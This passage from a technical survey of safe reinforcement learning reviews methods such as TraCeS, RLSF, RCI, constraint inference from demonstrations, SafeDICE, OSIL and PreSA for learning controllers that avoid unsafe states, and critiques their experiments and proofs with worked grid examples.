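These averages don't show whether TraCeS reached its stated goal of 90% acceptable runs. On a task called BallRun, it averaged 24.7 breaches, which could mean that every run was just inside the limit or that many were over it. Adjusting the requested percentage is also a poor way to control breaches. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the surrogate budget to a tenth, but average breaches fell only slightly on two of four tasks, stayed the same on one and rose from 16.3 to 20.4 on the fourth, Ant.

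In a small study, a simulated HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps. Each method was trained three times on 100 runs that a person had labelled. The same person then judged ten runs from each resulting controller without knowing which method had produced it. TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs, RLSF in 15 and C-T in 10. This is encouraging, but the five-run gap between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance, and TraCeS still failed in a third of its runs. Judging whether the HalfCheetah fell is also much easier than judging whether a car overtook too aggressively.

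### Choosing which runs to label

Because labels take effort to collect, both algorithms choose which runs to show the evaluator. RLSF picks *novel* runs, which contain at least a set number of states that no labelled run has visited. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so the algorithm multiplies each state by a random matrix, keeps only the signs of the result, and treats states with the same signs as the same state. In one test, this rule chose about 1,950 runs and led to better results than choosing 2,000 at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

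The rule has some odd gaps. Doubling every number in a state leaves all the signs unchanged, so the algorithm treats the original and doubled states as the same. It also ignores actions, because including them made performance worse. If a car has braked at a junction before and now accelerates, the run doesn't count as novel until the car reaches unfamiliar states. This makes RLSF's safety guarantee harder to apply, since the proof needs labels for every combination of state and action. Once the states along a route are familiar, the algorithm requests no more labels for it, so a harmless step that the vote has classed as unsafe may never be voted on again.

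TraCeS uses a network that outputs a distribution for each credit, and it picks the most uncertain runs, meaning those whose total surrogate cost has the largest standard deviation relative to its mean. With 1,000 labelled runs, random selection exceeded the budget on two of the 12 tasks, while this rule exceeded it on none. On several other tasks, random selection had fewer breaches. The main weakness of the rule is that the network's predictions can be confident but wrong. If it predicts with high confidence that laptops are harmless, runs over laptops will get low priority.

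### Spreading a stop over earlier steps

Neither of these methods suits a fixed set of recordings, because both need new labels as the controller changes. Gelo and colleagues designed RCI (redistribution-based cost inference) for offline learning from stop feedback.

RCI uses *return decomposition*, which *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced for delayed rewards. At each step of a run, a neural network predicts the run's total reward. The change that a step causes in this prediction becomes that step's reward. For example, if picking up a key raises a player's predicted final score from 10 to 50, that action gets a reward of 40, even though the points arrive much later. The learner therefore gets immediate feedback on which actions helped. On Atari games, this improved scores most where rewards were delayed.

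*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three simpler ways to divide a total among steps. The first shares it equally among all the steps, the second looks for per-step values whose sums fit the totals, and the third is a compromise that fits the totals using random subsets of steps. RLSF's treatment of a rejected segment is closest to equal sharing.

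In RCI, the total is 1 for a stopped run and 0 for a completed one. If $\hat C_t$ is the network's prediction after step $t$, the surrogate cost is

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},$$

with the prediction before the first step set to 0. The last step also gets the difference between the true label and the final prediction. The costs of a run therefore always add up to its label, however bad the predictions are.

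Take the same four runs on the grid, three of which continue from (1,0) onto the laptop. After the opening move, a perfect network predicts a stop with probability 0.75. It raises this to 1 if the robot moves right again, and lowers it to 0 if the robot moves up. The costs are:

| Run | Opening move to (1,0) | Next move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on the laptop | 0.75 | 0.25 (right) | 1 |
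| Goes around | 0.75 | −0.75 (up) | 0 |

The harmless opening move is assigned three times the cost of driving onto the laptop. Because it comes first, its cost reflects the overall share of recorded runs that ended in a stop. If more of the drivers had reached (1,0), the same move would have been assigned a lower cost. The costs therefore mark risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm.

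The learner can still choose correctly at (1,0), where moving right has a cost exactly 1 higher than moving up. This comparison matters more for control than how blame is assigned. But the learner has to add up the costs correctly to make it, and RCI has trouble doing this for two reasons.

The cost of a move depends on how the robot reached its current state. Suppose some other drivers entered (1,0) from above and rarely hit the laptop, so the network predicted a risk of only 0.2 when they arrived. Moving back up then had a cost of −0.2, compared with −0.75 for the robot that came from the left. The constrained learner treats cost as a function of only the current state and action, so if both cases are equally common, it learns the average, −0.475. The safe route of right and then up then has a total cost of 0.75 − 0.475 = 0.275 instead of 0, and a learner with a budget of 0.1 would reject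 it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the best redistribution generally depends on the previous state and action, and that the usual equation linking one step's value to the next then no longer holds.

The other problem is discounting. The proof that spreading out a cost leaves the same controllers within the budget holds only for undiscounted totals, but Gelo and colleagues define their constrained problem with discounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a breach at step 200 counts as 0.13, or as 0.37 if RCI moves its cost to step 100. *RUDDER* avoids this by assuming no discount, and RCI's proof would be sound under the same assumption.

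The training loss, as published, compares the network's prediction with the label only at the end of each run, but the costs depend on its predictions at every step. A network could therefore reach zero loss by outputting 0 until the last step and then the correct label, which would leave all the cost on the last step. It might also learn to predict stops from run length alone, since stopped runs are often shorter than completed ones. In the three sample runs that Gelo and colleagues plot, however, costs are higher on the steps leading up to the breach, so their trained network apparently did better than this.

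### How well RCI works

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on a simulated car in motorway traffic and a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard. Each data set contained 5,000 runs. An automated supervisor stopped the car when it came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and stopped the arm when it entered the sphere.

They trained controllers with the same offline algorithm on four versions of the data: one with no safety cost, one with a cost only at the stop, one with costs from a classifier that predicts whether a step belongs to an unsafe run or is the stop itself, and one with RCI's costs. They report that RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the motorway, RCI's maps of the learned risk also looked more sensible. With only the stop label, predicted cost was close to zero even near other vehicles, but with RCI it rose gradually as the car approached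 them.

There was no statistically significant loss of reward on the motorway compared with the controller that ignored safety ($p$ = 0.35). But the test had only five training runs per method and would miss a loss of one standard deviation about 70% of the time, so it is weak evidence that safety did not reduce reward.

The researchers also chose controllers using information that an offline learner may not have. For each method, they tried five safety budgets with three training runs each, and evaluated the controller with the fewest violations. Finding that controller presumably required test runs. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a user with only old recordings would have to choose a budget without test runs.

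Gelo and colleagues set the budgets at five percentiles of the total costs in the data, from the 10th to the 50th. If every total is 0 or 1, as the proof requires, these percentiles can give at most two different budgets. But the car behaved differently at the 10th and 30th percentiles, which suggests that the experiments used some other total, possibly a discounted one.

### Learning from wrong labels

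Real supervisors make mistakes, so both Low and colleagues and Gelo and colleagues tried corrupting the labels. With 1,000 labelled runs, 10% of them wrongly labelled, TraCeS still averaged fewer than 25 breaches on three of the four tasks tested. But on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, breaches rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with only 5% wrong labels and to 49.0 with 20%. The errors also lowered reward, which on AntRun fell from 494 with clean labels to 310 with 20% wrong labels.

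One test of RCI moved each stop up to 15 steps earlier or later. Another flipped the labels of 20% of runs, adding stops at random points in those that had been labeled safe. RCI's violation rate rose less than the rates of the methods that used the raw stops or the classifier.

A short calculation helps explain this. If the true probability of a stop is $p$ and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the network learns to predict

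$$0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p.$$

Each jump in the prediction is 60% as large as before but occurs at the same step. The cost keeps the same shape except for the correction at the end of each run, which restores the wrong label.

This works because the errors are random. If a supervisor always reacts 15 steps late, every stop shifts in the same direction, and averaging can't remove the shift. Averaging also can't help if a supervisor never stops the robot for driving over laptops. Neither set of experiments tested consistent errors like these, which seem more likely than random errors when the supervisor is a person.

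### Is stop feedback enough?

Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop feedback is "informationally sufficient" for safe offline learning and that richer supervision is not required. Their experiments show that it can be enough to learn much safer behaviour in two simulations, but the broader claim depends on the equivalence proof.

Even without the discounting problem, the proof only shows that no information in the label is lost, not that the label contained enough information. If nobody in the data ever drove over the laptop, then every label is 0, RCI's costs add up to 0 on every run, and the equivalence holds, but the learner has learned nothing about the laptop.

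The proof also applies to every run that a new controller might produce, and it requires the true label for the last step of each run. In offline learning, nobody labels those runs, so the learner has to guess their costs from the recorded ones. The theorem does not cover how good those guesses are.

The three earlier grid runs are a counterexample, since their stop feedback doesn't show whether (3,0) is forbidden. That determines whether a six-move route along row 1 that comes down at (3,0) is safe, but the recordings are identical in both cases. A learner can avoid this ambiguity by staying on the accepted six-move route, and RCI's offline algorithm is designed to stay close to the data. The recorded successes then keep the robot safe at least as much as the stop does. Gelo and colleagues list coverage as a limitation and note that too few safe runs can leave the controller underspecified.

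Stop feedback also gives no information about dangers that the supervisor isn't watching for. In the motorway experiment, only getting too close to another vehicle counted as a breach. Under the strictest budget, the controller kept a large distance from the other cars and then drove off the motorway.

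## Inferring constraints from safe and unsafe demonstrations

The car drove off the motorway because no label in its training data indicated that it should stay on the road. Human drivers follow that rule without being told, so recordings of their driving contain evidence of it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows how to extract such evidence when the learner knows the dynamics and the cost the demonstrator was trying to minimise. If the demonstrator passed up a lower-cost route, that route must break a constraint.

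### The cheaper route not taken

Suppose the demonstrator on the grid goes up one row, across and down, which takes 6 moves. The learner knows that each move costs 1 but not which cells are forbidden. The straight route to the same goal takes 4 moves, so if the demonstrator was minimising moves, at least one of the cells (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) must be forbidden. The learner can infer this without anyone entering a forbidden cell or rejecting a run.

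The data so far don't determine which of the three cells is unsafe. A six-move demonstration that passes through (1,0) and (3,0) but goes above the laptop would resolve the ambiguity, as would an accepted run along that route.

Chou and colleagues often replace only a short stretch of a demonstration, so that the lower-cost route crosses fewer unknown cells. A route with one unknown cell rules out half of the possible sets of forbidden cells, while a route with three rules out only an eighth.

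A computer can list every lower-cost route on a small grid, but a real machine has infinitely many, so the algorithm samples them with a method called *hit-and-run*. It treats a whole run as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the run. Starting from the demonstration, it picks a random direction, works out how far it can go while keeping the run physically possible and its cost below the demonstration's, jumps to a random point within that range, and repeats. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, solving a quadratic equation gives the ends of the range. Other cases need a slower search.

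The algorithm then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. An integer program looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper route}}O(z)\ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every sampled cheaper route. Usually many maps fit. To find the cells that must be forbidden, the algorithm assumes that one cell is safe and asks whether any map still fits. If none does, the cell is certainly forbidden. It repeats this for every cell that no demonstration has shown to be safe.

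Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. Four safe demonstrations alone narrowed these to 256, and adding the lower-cost routes narrowed them to 3. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three, because no lower-cost route passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

### What the inference can prove

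The algorithm can prove that a state is forbidden only if some lower-cost route contains that state and otherwise only safe ones. The forbidden state must therefore be within one step of a safe state. Chou and colleagues prove that if a machine moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, every state that can be proven forbidden lies within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's edge. If the laptop covered a 3 × 3 block of cells on a larger grid, no demonstration could prove that the middle cell was forbidden, since every route through it also crosses the laptop's outer cells.

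This would do little harm if the learner had identified the whole outer layer, because the robot can't reach the middle without crossing it. But when cost is based on path length, demonstrations reveal only part of the layer. Suppose a rug covers (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0). The six-move demonstration shows that at least one of these cells is forbidden, but no demonstration, whatever its start and goal, could show that a particular one is. For example, a route that enters (1,0) from (0,0) and leaves through (1,1) is no shorter than one through (0,1), so a demonstrator who takes the second route gives no evidence that (1,0) is forbidden. A planner that avoided only the cells proven to be forbidden could therefore drive the robot over a corner of the rug.

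For a machine that moves continuously, only the boundary of the unsafe region can be proved unsafe. Dividing the machine's path into cells lets the algorithm mark cells further inside the region, but it may then also mark safe cells outside it as unsafe. If the sampled points along a path can miss some cells, the general guarantee is only that these errors lie within a distance of the region equal to the machine's top speed multiplied by the duration of the longest sampled stretch. In a test with a simulated car, the longest stretch lasted 14.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the guarantee would allow errors up to 141 metres away, though the actual errors were much smaller.

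Describing the constraint in terms of the right feature can make it far easier to learn. In another test, a robot crossing hilly terrain had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The researchers gave the algorithm steepness as the relevant feature, and it recovered the exact limit from one demonstration. However, a user who supplies the right feature has already solved much of the problem. If the robot were avoiding mud instead, a map of slopes would lead to the wrong constraint.

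The same risk arises when the assumed cost leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. If the demonstrator took the upper row because the lower one was noisy, an algorithm that counts only moves will interpret this preference as a prohibition.

### When the demonstrator is merely slow

Now suppose that the only recording is the eight-move demonstration, and the learner assumes it is optimal. The straight route is shorter, so the learner correctly infers that it is unsafe. But the four safe six-move routes are also shorter, so the learner wrongly infers that they are unsafe too.

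The demonstration shows that (0,1), (4,1) and all of row 2 are safe, which leaves six uncertain cells, three in row 0 and three in row 1. Every shorter route must be unsafe, so each of these rows must contain at least one forbidden cell. Of the 64 possible maps, 47 satisfy all the conditions, but the correct map isn't among them. One of the 47 has an obstacle covering both (2,0) and (2,1). The eight-move run would be optimal around that obstacle, so the recording gives no evidence that the optimality assumption is wrong. Adding the six-move demonstration would expose the problem, because the integer program would then have no solution.

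Chou and colleagues deal with this by letting the user say how inefficient the demonstrator might be. If a demonstration costs $\hat c$ and is at most a fraction $\delta$ above the best safe cost, then the best safe cost is at least $\hat c/(1+\delta)$. The learner should condemn only those routes that satisfy

$$c(\xi)<\frac{\hat c}{1+\delta}.$$

On the grid, the demonstrator took 8 moves and the best safe route takes 6, so $\delta$ must be at least 1/3. At $\delta = 1/3$, the cut-off is 6. The six-move routes are no longer treated as unsafe, but the straight route still is. 56 of the 64 maps remain possible, including the correct one.

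The repair loses information. With an allowance of 100%, the cut-off falls to 4 and the learner can't identify even the straight route as unsafe. The same happens with the efficient six-move demonstration at an allowance of 50%. The learner can detect an obstacle only if avoiding it lengthens the route by more than the allowance.

Replacing short stretches also becomes less useful, because the bound applies to the cost of the whole run and the demonstrator may have wasted all the extra moves in one place. With $\delta=1/3$, a change to the eight-move run must save more than 2 moves to count as evidence, but changes that isolate a single cell usually save less.

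Choosing $\delta$ is also circular. To know how far a demonstrator was from the best safe run, the user needs to know the cost of that run, which depends on the constraint the algorithm is supposed to find.

A softer approach assigns a probability of being unsafe to routes that cost slightly less than the demonstration. Chou and colleagues tried this with people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. They treated routes costing less than 90% of the human's as certainly unsafe and lowered the probability steadily from 1 to 0 between 90% and 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some routes would be mislabeled. On the grid, the same rule would still label the six-move routes as certainly unsafe, since they cost only 75% as much as the demonstration.

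### Learning the constraint and the controller together

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* applies similar reasoning to problems too large for an explicit map. It alternates between training a controller to maximize reward under the current estimate of the constraint and tightening that estimate where the controller's runs differ from the demonstrations. It therefore treats high-reward behaviour that never appears in the demonstrations as suspect.

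In the version that Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe, a neural network $\phi$ estimates whether each action is allowed in each state. The probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is then

$$p(\tau)\ \propto\ e^{r(\tau)}\prod_t\phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward. Training chooses $\phi$ to make the demonstrations as likely as possible.

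The exponential allows for occasional inefficiency. With a reward of −1 per move, a particular six-move route is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as a particular eight-move one, so a single slow run is weak evidence that the faster route is forbidden. But if these were the only two routes and the demonstrator took the slow one ten times in a row, the model would put the probability of this at less than one in a billion unless the faster route were forbidden. A demonstrator who took the slow route out of habit would therefore lead the model to infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

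The product can also make the controller too cautious. A run of 100 steps with $\phi=0.99$ at each step scores only 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that a single unfamiliar step can make a whole run count as unsafe, so the controller may not learn how to return to safety after such a step. Conversely, they point out that a high enough reward can outweigh doubts about a few risky steps.

Other versions are meant to represent this uncertainty. VICRL learns a probability distribution over constraints. Another version looks for a constraint that, with a chosen probability, is at least as strict as the true one, and a third allows for demonstrators who follow different constraints.

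### Control barrier functions

A learned constraint shows which states to avoid, but not whether the machine can avoid them in time. A *control barrier function* combines the two. Like the function that Prabhakar and Billard fitted to failed and successful runs, it is positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. It must also satisfy a condition on the dynamics. If $h$ is the function and $f$ the dynamics, then every state $x$ with $h(x)\ge 0$ must have an allowed action $u$ for which

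$$h(f(x,u))\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1 .$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the action leads to another state where $h$ is at least zero. By induction, a controller that always chooses such an action stays in the safe region.

The distance to the wall minus the car's stopping distance is a better candidate for a barrier function than the distance alone. For the car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall, the distance alone does not qualify because it is still positive. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 48 metres, so the difference is about −47, which correctly indicates that the car cannot stop in time. At run time, a filter can check any controller's proposed action and change it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition.

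An algorithm can learn $h$ from safe demonstrations by making it positive in the recorded states and requiring the recorded actions to satisfy the condition. Each recorded action then proves that a suitable action exists in that state, much as a recorded success does in a safe set. However, a function that equals 1 everywhere also meets both requirements, so the algorithm needs examples of unsafe states. Without them, it can treat states at the edge of the data as unsafe. After the eight-move demonstration, this would put a barrier around the demonstrated route and keep the robot out of (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1). The robot would stay off the laptop but could not find a faster route.

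The guarantee also depends on the dynamics model being accurate and on the condition holding between the recorded states as well as at them, and a good fit to the data doesn't prove either.

### SafeQIL and the value of familiar states

SafeQIL, the method that Papadopoulos and Vouros propose, doesn't try to recover the constraint. It gives the controller a reason to stay in, or return to, states like those in the demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from a demonstration, and the reward at each step becomes

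$$R=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In a familiar state, where $\phi$ is close to 1, the controller's reward is close to the task reward. With a task reward of 1 and $\phi=0.1$, the controller's reward is 0.1 − 2.07, or about −2. A controller that has left familiar states can raise its future reward by returning to them.

SafeQIL also limits the future reward that the controller predicts from unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds a similar demonstrated state and penalises any prediction above that state's value. It measures similarity by the angle between the lists of numbers that describe the two states. Like RLSF's rule for choosing novel runs, this measure can't distinguish a state from one in which every number is twice as large.

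Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. The controllers also learned by trial and error, so they could break constraints during training. Each cell in the table gives the reward followed by the safety cost, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Human | Trained on reward alone | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 11.4; 0 | 27.5; 49.2 | 21.9; 63.0 | 5.3; 34.2 |
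| Point Circle | 24.3; 0 | 58.8; 392.2 | 26.3; 5.5 | 27.1; 29.3 |
| Car Button | 14.1; 0 | 19.5; 299.3 | −14.1; 34.7 | −3.8; 70.1 |
| Car Push | 7.5; 0 | 1.5; 245.4 | −9.1; 55.8 | −0.6; 57.2 |

SafeQIL's safety cost was 30% to 92% lower than that of the controller trained on reward alone. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but on two of these its reward was far below zero. On Point Goal, VICRL was less safe than the controller trained on reward alone.

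SafeQIL compares less well with the human demonstrators, who never broke a constraint. Its average cost was between 29 and 70, and on three of the four tasks it earned less reward than they did. Its results also varied a lot; on Car Button, the standard deviation of its cost was 73, larger than the average.

It is also unclear how much the limit on optimism helps. When the researchers removed it on Point Goal, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0. They conclude that the limit makes safety more consistent, though three training runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

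On the grid, SafeQIL would have much the same trouble with the eight-move demonstration as the other methods. Neither the middle of row 1 nor the laptop's cell appears in the recording, so both are unfamiliar. The task reward can't distinguish them as safe and unsafe either, because driving over the laptop is faster. The learner needs some evidence of unsafe behaviour.

### Subtracting the unsafe runs

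Many organisations have such evidence. A delivery company, for example, may keep footage of every crash and a much larger archive of journeys that nobody has reviewed. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of data: a small set of *non-preferred* runs, which break a constraint, and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe runs. It learns offline, whereas RLSF and TraCeS request labels for the controller's own runs.

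The idea is to subtract the unsafe behaviour from the mixture. Let $d(s,a)$ be how often a group of drivers takes action $a$ in state $s$, as a share of all their steps (with later steps counting for less). If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is unsafe, then

$$d^U=(1-\alpha)\,d^P+\alpha\,d^N\qquad\text{and so}\qquad d^P=\frac{d^U-\alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha},$$

where $U$, $P$ and $N$ stand for the unlabelled, preferred and non-preferred behaviour. SafeDICE looks for a controller whose behaviour is as close as possible to $d^P$. In practice, it clones the unlabelled data but gives each step a weight, so that steps typical of the non-preferred runs count for little.

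Because $\alpha$ is unknown, SafeDICE estimates it as the smallest value of the ratio $d^U/d^N$ at any step. Suppose 30% of the unlabelled drivers go over the laptop and no safe driver does. The move onto the laptop is then 30% as common in the unlabelled data as in the non-preferred data, which gives the correct $\alpha$ of 0.3. If safe drivers instead make every move at least a tenth as often as unsafe drivers do, the estimate rises to at least 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and SafeDICE subtracts too much.

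Jang and colleagues state that, as a result, the probabilities that the estimated and true $d^P$ give to any event differ by at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest ratio of $d^P$ to $d^N$. The published proof has a sign error in a denominator, and correcting it gives a bound of $\epsilon$. The correction makes little difference, raising the bound from about 9 to 10 percentage points when $\epsilon=0.1$.

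A more practical worry is that a single classifier error can make SafeDICE's estimate of $\alpha$ far too low. SafeDICE estimates the ratio with a classifier that outputs the probability $c$ that a step comes from the non-preferred set, then takes the smallest value of $1/c-1$ in the data as its estimate of $\alpha$. If the true $\alpha$ is 0.3, a perfect classifier never outputs more than 0.77. But if the classifier outputs 0.99 for even one step, the estimate falls to 0.01, and SafeDICE subtracts almost nothing.

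Jang and colleagues used two controllers to create the data for three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, controlling a two-legged robot and controlling a four-legged robot. Both controllers earned high rewards, but only one had learned to avoid safety costs. SafeDICE was safer than plain cloning and three other methods on almost every measure, without losing reward. The exception was the average cost of the worst 10% of pole-balancing runs, where some starting positions made a breach unavoidable. SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the researchers reduced the number of labelled runs from 50 to 5.

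It was also safer on two navigation tasks, Goal and Button. On Button it earned little reward, apparently because the safe runs in the data also earned little.

### Runs that are neither safe nor terrible

SafeDICE assumes that the unlabelled data contain two kinds of behaviour, one safe and one unsafe, but real drivers vary more than that. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows any level of safety cost in the unlabelled runs but assumes that all the runs earn high rewards.

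OSIL learns a cost for each step by comparing pairs of short segments, one from a non-preferred run and one from an unlabelled run. It uses the same formula as T-REX, except that it predicts which segment has the higher cost. Training always treats the non-preferred segment as the worse one. Some unlabelled runs are just as dangerous, so this is sometimes wrong, but it only has to be right on average. A second training term gives steps from the same segment similar representations, and removing it made the controllers less safe overall.

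The controller then solves

$$\min_\pi\ -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim U}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]\le b .$$

The first part is behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data. In the second part, $Q_{\tilde c}$ is the controller's expected total learned cost from the start of a run, and $b$ is a budget. OSIL doesn't learn a reward and instead relies on the fact that a controller close enough to a high-reward demonstrator will also earn a high reward. The practical algorithm replaces the constraint, including $b$, with a penalty for high cost. The user then has to choose the strength of the penalty, a choice the budget was meant to avoid.

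Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on three tasks with a speed limit and three navigation tasks, using 50 non-preferred runs for each. They report that it outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over all six tasks. SafeDICE did about as badly as plain cloning on most tasks, which they attribute to its assumption of two kinds of behaviour. OSIL still did better than the competing methods on a navigation task when 20% of the non-preferred labels were wrong, though it got steadily worse as errors increased.

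The learned cost closely matched the true cost of whole runs on three of the six tasks, but only partly on the other three, which included Point Goal and Point Button. On those two, OSIL was safe but earned less reward than a version that used the true cost, possibly because the non-preferred runs contained useful behaviour. These runs earned a higher average reward than the unlabelled runs on every task (30.7 compared with 27.2 on Point Button, for example), so an algorithm that learns to avoid them may also learn to avoid some of the behaviour that earns reward.

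### What "non-preferred" has to mean

The opposite mix-up is more dangerous. People may label a run non-preferred because it was clumsy or slow, and a learner can't distinguish these labels from ones given for safety reasons.

Suppose four warehouse runs are labelled bad. One drives over the laptop, and the other three take the slow route along row 2. The unlabelled data contain ten fast runs; five drive over the laptop and five take a six-move route. The laptop's cell appears in 25% of the bad runs and 50% of the unlabelled ones, so driving over it looks like a sign of good driving. Row 2 looks like the clearest sign of bad driving, even though it is safe.

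A cost learned by comparing these sets would penalise row 2 and tend to favour driving over the laptop. SafeDICE would fail differently, because row 2 never appears in the unlabelled data. The smallest ratio is therefore zero, so SafeDICE would estimate that there is no bad behaviour to subtract and clone the unlabelled data as they are. The robot would then drive over the laptop half the time.

In an experiment of this kind, Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward runs to both the unlabelled set and the non-preferred set, which also held the dangerous runs. No method they tested, including OSIL, learned to be safe on either of the two navigation tasks. They explain that a robot can earn a low reward by standing still, going in circles or heading the wrong way, so a small set of examples can't cover all the ways to do a task badly. The dangerous runs are then too few to show what they have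 in common.

The non-preferred runs should therefore be as skilful as the rest of the data and differ from them mainly in safety. They also need to cover the different kinds of danger. A controller trained on fifty recordings of cars running red lights may learn to stop at traffic lights, but not to give cyclists enough room.

### Asking about skill and safety separately

Another option is to show people pairs of short segments and ask both which one does the task better and whether each is safe, as in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026). A run over the laptop can then be labelled as both the faster of the two and unsafe. This requires many more labels. In the simulated experiments, the paper's method, PreSA, used 10,000 pairs, with 10,000 comparisons and 20,000 safety labels.

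PreSA doesn't learn a separate reward or safety cost. It uses the controller itself to predict the answers. Each segment $\sigma$ gets a score

$$\psi_\pi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is positive if the controller $\pi$ is more likely to take the segment's actions than a reference controller cloned from the data. If $y$ is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the predicted probability of the correct label is

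$$p_\pi(y\mid\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi_\pi(\sigma)-z)}},$$

where $z$ is the average score. Suppose the controller is half as likely as the reference to take each action in an unsafe ten-step segment. With $\beta=1$, no discount and an average score of 0, the segment scores −6.9 and the probability of the correct label is 99.9%. To predict safety labels well, the controller has to become less likely to act as it would in unsafe segments.

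Training maximises the probability of the recorded comparisons, computed by putting a similar score into T-REX's formula, while keeping the average of $p_\pi(y\mid\sigma)$ at or above a threshold $\delta$. This $\delta$ is not the share of runs that will be safe, and it is unrelated to the allowance for slow demonstrators. On a task in which a simulated drone flies in a circle, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54.

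Gong and colleagues also prove that the average probability measured on the data is close to its true value. With 20,000 labelled segments and 95% confidence, the part of the error that depends only on sample size is about 1 percentage point, and another part depends on how flexible the controller is. They conclude that a controller that looks safe on the data will remain safe in use. But the proof covers only new segments from the same source as the recorded ones, and a new controller produces its own segments. The controller could label every recorded segment correctly and still enter a state that none of them contains.

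PreSA kept the average safety cost within the limit on 14 of the 17 simulated tasks with reported results, and exceeded it by 27% to 96% on the other three. Cloning only the segments labelled safe met the limit on 7 tasks, perhaps because a segment can look safe but lead to a breach a few seconds later.

Cloning only complete runs with a safe total cost is much simpler than PreSA and did almost as well. It met the limit on 13 tasks and earned a higher average reward than PreSA in two of the three groups of tasks. Gong and colleagues class it as a method with access to the true costs, but it needs only one label per run. It is probably worth trying first when plenty of complete, safe recordings are available.

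The last experiment used human feedback on simulated driving. Some controllers learned from PreSA's two questions, and others from a single question about which segment was better overall. Human judges, who didn't know which method had produced each run, then rated 30 runs per method on each task. They judged 87% of PreSA's runs safe at an intersection, compared with 80% for the single question, and 83% compared with 73% on U-turns. These gaps are only two or three runs per task, so they are weak evidence for asking two separate questions. The judges still rated about one in seven of PreSA's runs unsafe.

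## How flawed data can make a controller unsafe

PreSA's unsafe runs show that safety labels can reduce danger without removing it. Labels describe only what is in the data, which may leave out important states, include habits that work only under the demonstrator's conditions, or contain misleading cues or tampered examples.

### States missing from the data

An offline learner has to estimate the cost of any action that the recordings don't show. Because it chooses the action with the lowest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose cost it has underestimated, as SAVED's planner does.

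Suppose a robot has a safety budget of 0.2 and can choose from 20 untried routes, each with a true safety cost of 0.5. Its estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the 20 estimates averages 0.13, and at least one route appears to be within the budget about three times in four. With 200 routes, this is almost certain, so a more thorough search makes the robot more likely to mistake an unsafe route for a safe one.

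A robot that could try a route would discover its real cost and could correct a wrong estimate. In offline learning, the robot can't try the route, so the error remains. Temporal-difference learning can then spread the error to other states, because the estimate for each state includes the estimate for the next one. Gelo and colleagues call the resulting unreliability *extrapolation error*.

Clones also do badly where data are missing. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) had a simulated humanoid pick up a small parcel, turn it and insert it into a receptacle with 10 mm of clearance on each side. A hand-written expert controller provided 297 successful demonstrations at between half and twice normal speed. At 2.25 times normal speed, just outside this range, the expert succeeded in 80 of 100 runs and the clone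 in 36. At 2.5 times, the expert succeeded in 29 and the clone in none. The clone had already begun to fall behind the expert within the recorded range, so missing data can't explain the whole gap.

The most direct remedy is to collect data in the states the controller reaches. When that is too dangerous or expensive, the usual alternative is pessimism, which means using cautious estimates for states and actions that the data covers poorly.

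### Pessimism and its drawbacks

A *pessimistic* learner treats an action as worse than its estimate suggests if the data don't support it. One way to do this is to choose the action that minimises

$$\hat Q(s,a)+\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

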